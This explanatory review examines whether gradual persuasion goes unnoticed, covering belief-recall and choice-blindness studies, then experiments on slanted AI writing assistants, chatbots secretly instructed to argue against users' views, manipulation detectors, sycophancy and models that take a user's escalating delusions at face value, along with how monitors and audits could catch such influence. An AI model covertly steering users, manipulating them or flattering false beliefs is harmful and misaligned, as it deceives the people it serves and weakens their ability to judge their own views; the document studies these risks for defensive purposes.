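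In the table, 1 is the most extreme form of a student's original view and 9 is the opposite extreme.

| Experiment and text | Original belief | Belief after reading | Recalled original belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| First, agreeing text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Second, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Second, agreeing text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

Students who read an opposing text changed their beliefs by nearly 1.8 points in both experiments, but the earlier beliefs they recalled implied a change of only 0.44 points, about a quarter of the actual change.

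Some of this error would have occurred without an opposing text. Wolfe and Williams selected students who had given extreme first answers, which tend to drift towards the middle. Even the students who read a text on their own side recalled their first answer as 0.42 points more moderate than it was. Subtracting that group's figures from both the change and the recall error still leaves students missing roughly two thirds of the change.

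The students who changed their minds most also misremembered their earlier views most. This link is probably weaker than it looks, because both the change and the memory error are calculated from the same first answer. If a student carelessly ticked 2 in September and later gave 4 as both her current view and her remembered one, she would seem to have changed her mind and forgotten it, even if her view had been 4 all along.

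The researchers found no evidence that careful reading helped students recall their old beliefs. Students who were better at recognising sentences from the text, or who could list more of its evidence, were no more accurate.

Wolfe and Williams offer two explanations. One is that people's current view comes to mind most easily, so they base their answers about the past on it. The other, which comes from the psychologist Michael Ross, is that people assume their opinions are stable and infer what they used to think from what they think now. In both experiments the students stated their current belief first, so the old objection to Bem and McConnell could also apply here. But when Wolfe, Williams and colleagues varied the order of the two questions in later research, the order made no difference to the answers.

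The students may not have had much of an opinion to remember, though. Few probably had children, and some may have made up their first answer while filling in the survey. Someone who has argued about the bypass at council meetings for a year probably remembers which side she was on.

People also report changes of mind that don't seem to have happened. According to Wolfe and Williams, people who read arguments on both sides of a controversy often say afterwards that their views have become more extreme, but ratings taken before and after reading tend not to show this. A person's sense of whether their opinion has changed is therefore weak evidence of whether it has.

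### Whether forgetting favours small steps

Suppose the receiver misses three quarters of any change in her beliefs, as the students did. If a single study moves her belief about the bypass from 50% to 95%, she will recall starting at about 84% and notice a change of 11 points.

Over nine steps of five points, the result depends on how the error arises. If she works out her old opinion from her current one whenever someone asks, she again recalls about 84%, and the persuader gains nothing by going slowly. But if each step overwrites her memory before the next one arrives, then after the first step she would be at 55% and recall having been at about 54%, and the next step would start from that mistaken memory. She would never think she had moved more than 1.7 points, although by the end she would have moved 45.

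Wolfe and Williams favour the first account, proposing that people don't monitor changes in belief as they happen and reconstruct the old belief only when they need it. The line-drawing experiment by Gershman, Radulescu and colleagues fits the second account better, since gradual change blurred people's memory of the early lines. But that experiment didn't involve opinions, and the spanking experiments changed beliefs in one step. A trial that compared sudden and gradual persuasion could decide between the accounts by asking both groups what they originally believed.

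### Endorsing answers they never gave

The students in those experiments had weeks in which to forget. In other experiments, people lost track of answers they had given minutes earlier.

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that a choice presented as one's own is not the one that was made. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey of moral opinions and used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. When participants discussed the survey, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals. Participants often argued coherently for the opposite of the answers they had given moments before.

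The researchers changed the record of what participants believed without first persuading them to change their minds, so the experiment tests whether people know their own views well enough to reject a false account of them.

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, did the same with voters in the last weeks of the 2010 Swedish election. Participants stated how they intended to vote and rated their agreement with 12 statements on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, such as whether to raise petrol taxes. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet with answers favouring the other coalition and stuck it over the original answers. A control group of 47 discussed their real answers.

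On average, the experimenter altered 6.8 answers per person and moved each by 36 points on a 100-point scale. People discussed about four of the altered answers and corrected 22% of those. Just under half corrected none. Those who corrected an answer said they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one person suspected a trick. When the experimenter added up the answers, 92% accepted a total that put them on the opposite side from where they had started.

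The experiment is also a rough check on whether larger changes are easier to notice. On average, the answers that people corrected had been moved no further than the ones they let pass. The comparison was not controlled, though, because the experimenter chose each alteration to look believable and would have avoided the most conspicuous ones.

Voting intentions then moved towards the false total by 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points towards the real total in the control group. Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% of the voters were open to changing sides. That figure includes 12% who were undecided throughout, 6% who began undecided and made up their minds, and 29% who left the side they started on. About a third of this last group crossed to the other side, and the rest became undecided. People with stronger voting intentions were somewhat less likely to change,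 but those who felt certain of their political views were no better at spotting the altered answers.

The experimenters revealed the trick immediately afterwards, so this study can't show whether the shift would have lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested that in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* by asking people about the same issues again a week later, and found that their attitudes were still closer to the false answers. The shift was larger among people who had given reasons for the altered answers than among those who had only confirmed them, which suggests that people partly persuade themselves when they explain a view they never held. *Depolarizing American voters* reports a similar result in the United States, but claims only that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates "at least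 momentarily".

Not every attempt has worked. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran the choice blindness procedure in Argentina, in person and online, and found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident about altered answers than about genuine ones, even when they failed to correct the altered ones, so they evidently sensed that something was wrong with those answers.

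*Restoring sight in choice blindness* uses measurements of participants' pupils and behaviour to argue that many of them detect a false outcome, and that some of those who do may not report it. They may be reluctant to contradict a researcher, or may assume that they made the mistake themselves. The 22% of altered answers that Swedish voters corrected is therefore best read as a minimum for the share they noticed.

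Even so, these results cast some doubt on whether a receiver could protect herself by checking a record of what she used to think. Many people trusted a written record over their own memory, so a persuader who could edit the record would have little need to change her beliefs slowly.

### Slow change outside persuasion

Vision research has directly compared slow and sudden change. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer showed in 2000 that people often miss a large change to a picture, such as an object changing colour, if it happens gradually over several seconds. They would notice the same change immediately if it happened suddenly in front of them. Both versions start and end with the same images, so this is evidence that gradualness can hide a change.

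The finding that people miss slow visual changes may not carry over to beliefs. A sudden change on a screen produces a flicker that draws the eye to it, and a slow change doesn't. When a blink or a blank screen interrupts the view, people often miss sudden changes too. It isn't clear that a sudden change of opinion produces anything like the flicker. Goethals and Reckman's students reversed their views within one discussion, apparently without noticing.

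Weather is an example on a longer timescale. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and Lehner (2019) studied when Americans tweet about the temperature, using what UC Davis reports were 2.18 billion tweets posted between March 2014 and November 2016. People commented more when the temperature was unusual for the place and time of year, but less when the same weather had also occurred in recent years. Moore and colleagues estimate that people judge normal weather by the past two to eight years. Against a baseline that moves this quickly, projected temperatures hardly look unusual at any point this century, even though they rise substantially in absolute terms.

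The researchers also checked the mood of the tweets. Extreme temperatures made people just as unhappy after they had stopped remarking on them, so people had not adapted to them. Their baseline for what was worth mentioning had shifted, in the same way that a sliding baseline can hide drift from a monitor.

But we can't tell from a tweet what its author remembers. Someone may know that summers used to be cooler and see no point in posting about it again. The data also cover less than three years, so Moore and colleagues inferred how fast the baseline moves by comparing places with different temperature histories, rather than by following the same people as their summers warmed. They studied responses to changes in the weather and did not test whether people noticed changes in their own opinions.

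People do seem to notice a sudden break with the past. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* surveyed 1,605 people about how the weather in 2022 compared with earlier years. Those who had lived through more record-breaking days reported more excessive heat, even when the analysis controlled for other features of the weather. The effect was small, at less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale for ten extra record days, and the study detected no effect on belief in climate change. So people may notice a record-breaking day without changing what they believe, let alone noticing such a change.

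### Writing with a slanted assistant

An AI writing assistant that finishes people's sentences can favour one side of an issue without presenting itself as an advocate. The researcher Sterling Williams-Ceci points out in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that such assistants are already part of Gmail, Google Docs and social media.

The first large experiment used GPT-3, a language model now several generations old. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. The assistant's slant affected both the opinions in the posts, which 500 independent judges rated, and the opinions the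 writers gave in a survey afterwards.

The posts may have changed only because the writers accepted convenient wording. The survey is better evidence that their opinions changed, because they answered it without the assistant's help. But they took it soon after writing, so it doesn't show whether the new opinions lasted.

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024). *Science Advances* published the work in 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. People again wrote about public issues while an assistant offered one-sided suggestions, and their answers in a later survey moved towards the assistant's position. Most were unaware that the suggestions were biased or that the assistant had influenced them.

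Noticing a writing assistant's slant is different from noticing a change in one's own opinion. A writer might see that every suggestion favours one side and still believe her opinion hasn't changed, or she might know she has changed her mind but think the assistant summarised the issue fairly. To distinguish the two, researchers could record people's opinions before the writing task and ask them to recall those opinions afterwards, as Wolfe and Williams did.

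Of these experiments, the autocomplete study comes closest to testing persuasion in small steps, since each suggestion is only a few words long and the writer can accept or ignore it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues also had some people read similar suggestions as ordinary text, which changed attitudes less than using the assistant did. The small steps could explain this difference, but so could the act of writing alone, because people who used the assistant were also composing their own argument. Writing an essay changed attitudes in Bem and McConnell's experiment, and giving reasons strengthened the effect of the false survey answers. The autocomplete experiment also took place in one sitting, so it did not test persuasion over a longer period.

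The researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes. The failure of the advance warning is hard to explain if suspicion protects people from persuasion, because warning them beforehand is about the most direct way to make them suspicious. A similar warning also made little difference in the conspiracy experiment.

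The later warning may have failed because people no longer remembered what they originally believed. A writer who learns that the suggestions were slanted knows that they may have shifted her view, and perhaps in which direction. To undo the shift, she would also need to know how large it was, which would require remembering what she thought before she started. Showing people their earlier answers along with the warning might work better, provided that the answers were genuine.

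## Whether gradual influence by AI systems can be detected

Someone who talks to a chatbot every day for months gives it many chances to change her mind a little at a time. She also leaves a complete written record that a monitor could search for signs of influence. But the record doesn't show what she came to believe, and experiments suggest that this is only loosely related to what the chatbot wrote.

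### Influence over weeks

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent research suggests that AI systems are more persuasive to people who have longer and more personal conversations with them. This could be simply because these people read more of what the systems write. Gradual persuasion has an advantage only if the same content persuades better in small steps than all at once.

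The best evidence on detecting gradual AI influence comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 American voters a purpose-built chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against 1,422 participants' views on universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The chatbot was to raise UBI only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks, and 632 of them were then due to have one openly persuasive conversation about UBI.

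The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a proposal to pay every adult $1,500 a month changed by about 1 percentage point with covert persuasion and 21 with the open conversation. Seven weekly surveys detected no effect in any week and showed no clear sign that the effect was growing.

UBI never came up for 40% of the covert group, so they received no persuasion. The rest encountered it in about 3.7 conversations on average. Sentences naming UBI totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, so these people read roughly 200 words about it over the eight weeks, close to the 212 words in the open conversation. Yet the estimated effect on people who received the covert arguments was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

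This comes close to comparing the same amount of persuasion delivered at once and in small pieces, and the small pieces were much less persuasive. It isn't a clean test of the information-rate threshold, because the covert mentions did not always argue the assigned side, the open conversation probably made arguments in other sentences too, and people were busy with something else when they came across a remark about UBI. The effect of early remarks may also have faded. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the arguments was 0.14. Still, these results don't suggest that people accept small steps and resist large ones.

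Opinions also moved no further among the third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings than among the third with the fewest, even though the first group had more persuasive conversations on average (1.87 compared with 0.78).

The covert persuasion didn't escape notice entirely. Participants rated the chatbot 0.13 standard deviations higher for trying to persuade them than the control group did, and they were less willing to keep using it. The open conversation raised the same rating by 1.55. Relative to how far it moved opinions, the covert persuasion was therefore about as noticeable as the open kind. (The comparison is rough, since one group rated eight weeks of use and the other a single conversation.)

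Changes in attitudes towards chatbots themselves may accumulate more easily. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. With each session, people felt closer to the chatbot, thought it more competent and became more willing to take its advice. Closeness and perceived competence rose at about the same rate whether or not the chatbot had personal information about them. By the end, participants also found it more acceptable for people to share intimate information with chatbots or seek friendship from them. But the study had no comparison group that didn't talk to a chatbot, so some of the change could have come from answering the same questions repeatedly.

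*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer study in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. It rose by 11.6 points among those assigned to personal topics and fell by 1.2 points among those assigned to impersonal ones. The researchers varied the topic and whether people typed or spoke, but didn't try to persuade anyone, so a monitor looking for arguments in favour of AI companionship might have found none. They asked about these preferences only before and after the 28 days, so the study can't show whether the preferences changed gradually or after a single conversation.

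### Manipulative language and changes in belief

A monitor who can't ask people what they believe might look for manipulative language instead. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested in *The Hidden Puppet Master* whether such language shows how far people's beliefs move.

The experiment included 1,035 people in the United States and Britain, each of whom chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. Participants rated a related statement on a slider from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk. They then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again. Depending on the condition, GPT-4o had a harmful hidden aim, a hidden aim meant to benefit the user, or no hidden aim. Some versions also used a profile of the participant. The belief shift was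 the second rating minus the first.

The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using prompts from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation or unethical persuasion. They compared the scores with the size of the belief shift, ignoring its direction. Eight of the nine scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a weak but distinguishable correlation of 0.137.

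These detectors look for manipulative language, which doesn't always persuade. Flattery may not change a reader's mind, and a plain, one-sided suggestion may change it without resembling any listed tactic. The comparison was also hard for the detectors because it ignored the direction of belief change, which grouped people who accepted the message with people who moved away from it. In addition, people don't place a slider in exactly the same spot twice, even when their beliefs haven't changed.

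AI models did better when asked to predict the second rating directly. Four models were given the conversation, the statement and the first rating, and the shifts they predicted correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores made little consistent difference.

Those correlations are less useful for judging individuals than they sound. GPT-4o, the best model, had an average error of 14.3 points when predicting the second rating. Ratings moved by nearly 16 points on average, so predicting no change for everyone would have been only slightly less accurate. Part of the correlation could also come from the first rating, because a person who starts at 95 has far more room to fall than to rise. A monitor with only the transcript would not have that rating.

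### Telling users about the tactics as they happen

Detection could protect the receiver if she could see what the monitor found. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface that makes this possible. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns the user that the chatbot could be manipulative. The interface then tags replies that use emotional, cognitive or social pressure. The user can open a tagged reply to see the relevant phrase, an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve. A summary keeps a running count across the conversation.

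In the trial, published in October 2026, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief, such as that risky investments are a good idea. The 250 people with an ordinary chat window moved 15.3 points towards that belief on a 100-point scale. The 238 people with the interface moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The group with the interface also trusted the chatbot's intentions less and thought its advice more biased.

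Warnings had made little difference in the earlier experiments with slanted writing assistants and conspiracy theories. Those warnings were general, whereas this interface marked particular phrases during the conversation, which may be why it worked. But the trial had no group that received only the opening notice, and no group that saw tags on randomly chosen replies, so the accuracy of the tags may not have mattered. Some participants may also have left their sliders in place because they didn't want to seem gullible.

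The tags were accurate because the chatbot wrote a plan before each reply, naming any tactic and hidden aim it would use, and the interface took its tags from that plan. Such plans are rarely available outside a laboratory. When two researchers tried to identify tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, with kappa values of 0.35 to 0.49 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). An AI classifier's agreement with them was close to chance, at 0.01 to 0.11.

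The trial also lasted a single session. Over months, users might stop reading the tags, as people often do with familiar warnings. They might also come to distrust good advice. After the researchers revealed the deception, trust in AI assistants had fallen in both groups, and belief that assistants have users' best interests in mind had fallen more among people who used the interface.

### Agreement that builds up

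A chatbot can also strengthen a user's false belief just by agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training AI models on people's ratings of their responses may reward the models for manipulating users. It also describes growing evidence of manipulation through sycophancy, or excessive agreement.

A chatbot's agreement could mislead even someone who applies Bayes' rule correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that a user thinks her chatbot agrees with 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Each time it agrees with her on a separate piece of evidence for a theory, she triples the odds that the theory is true, so three agreements take her from 50% to 96%. If the chatbot actually agrees with 80% of false claims, each agreement should multiply her odds by only 1.125, and she should end at 59%. None of the three replies has to contain a manipulative tactic. She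 overestimates the chatbot's reliability, which a monitor can't detect from the transcript. The monitor could, however, find the true rates by testing the same chatbot on claims already known to be true or false.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) examined how chatbots respond when a user's beliefs become steadily more extreme. The researchers wrote 30 messages from a fictional man who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep. He begins with ordinary worries about online privacy and gradually develops psychotic ideas in which AI plays a part. In late 2025, the researchers sent one message a day to each of 15 AI models, and four raters judged whether each reply took his ideas at face value or recognised a possible mental health problem.

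The three models in the Claude 4.5 family first recognised a problem between days 3 and 6, and two versions of GPT-5.1 did so on days 7 and 14. Six other models took between 21 and 26 days. The remaining four, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5, never did. Their replies offered more emotional support as the man's condition worsened, but didn't treat it as an illness. Both versions of GPT-5.1 recognised the problem but never suggested that he take a break from the chatbot.

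This experiment tested AI models with scripted messages instead of real users. The script stayed the same whatever the model wrote, so the results can't show whether any reply would have strengthened or weakened a real person's delusion. The experiment also tested each model in only one conversation, and companies have since released newer models.

Sterna and colleagues argue that safety tests which grade replies to isolated messages miss this kind of deterioration, because each reply may look harmless even when the whole conversation does not. One could test this directly by sending the later messages to a model that hadn't seen the earlier ones. The researchers also consider one early intervention premature. On day 3, when the man had mentioned one bad night and a worry about being watched, Claude Haiku 4.5 was already advising him to stop talking to it and seek professional help. As with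 a CUSUM alarm, a model that reacts to weaker signs will catch more real problems but raise more false alarms.

### What a monitor could watch

Software can easily check each reply on its own as it appears, without storing the user's history. But a single remark about UBI looks innocent, and false alarms easily outnumber correct detections when covert persuasion is rare. In the UBI experiment, the subject came up in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. A detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag about 31 conversations correctly and 48 wrongly in every 1,000.

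Whole conversations contain more information. In the study by Shi and colleagues, users who received more replies validating their feelings over the month were more likely to prefer AI for personal issues afterwards, even after allowing for their initial preference. The replies didn't necessarily cause the change, because people who were warming to the chatbot may have drawn more of them. Looking for such patterns requires keeping and analysing months of private conversation, some about illness or relationships. The participants had consented to this, but most chatbot users have not agreed to let researchers read their conversations.

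An auditor may be able to detect covert instructions like those in the UBI experiment without seeing anyone's conversations. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could send it the same prompts regularly and watch for changes. Suppose an unmodified chatbot mentions UBI in 2% of replies to questions about jobs and money, and a modified one in 25%. At the 6.9-nat threshold used earlier for CUSUM, an auditor would need about 16 prompts to detect the difference. An auditor who didn't know the topic would have to test many. Covering 1,000 topics with the same overall risk of a false alarm would take about 32 prompts each, or 32,000 in total, which is still a modest job for software. The auditor would also need test accounts with different stated opinions, because the chatbot in the experiment argued against each participant's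 existing view.

An audit of this kind can show what a chatbot is trying to do, but only records of people's beliefs can show whether it succeeds, and those records are very noisy. The margin of error in the UBI experiment implies that a typical person's final answers differed by about 0.45 standard deviations from what her earlier answers predicted, for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. If that variation were independent from week to week, a monitor using CUSUM on one person's weekly answers would need about 22 answers to detect a change as large as the open conversation produced. It would need about 2,400 answers, collected over more than 45 years, to detect the change produced by the covert persuasion.

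Averaging over many people solves part of this problem. With 2,566 people and a comparison group, Velez and colleagues could barely distinguish the covert effect from zero. The weekly surveys paid $2 each, so seven rounds with about 2,500 people cost roughly $35,000 in participant payments alone. Group averages also reveal much less about each person than individual records do, but they can't identify the few users a chatbot has strongly influenced.

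A monitor who tracks only people's opinions could miss a chatbot that is changing their behaviour. In petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the versions of AI persuasion that most increased support for a petition were not generally the ones that led the most people to sign it.

The law offers limited guidance on which of these to watch. The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A slow drift in someone's opinion of UBI might not meet that test. EU data protection law gives special protection to information about political opinions and health, so a company that tracked users' beliefs, even to protect those users, would need explicit consent or another legal exception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that rules strict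 enough to limit manipulation would probably also restrict useful applications such as teaching and emotional support, which also work by changing what people think over time.
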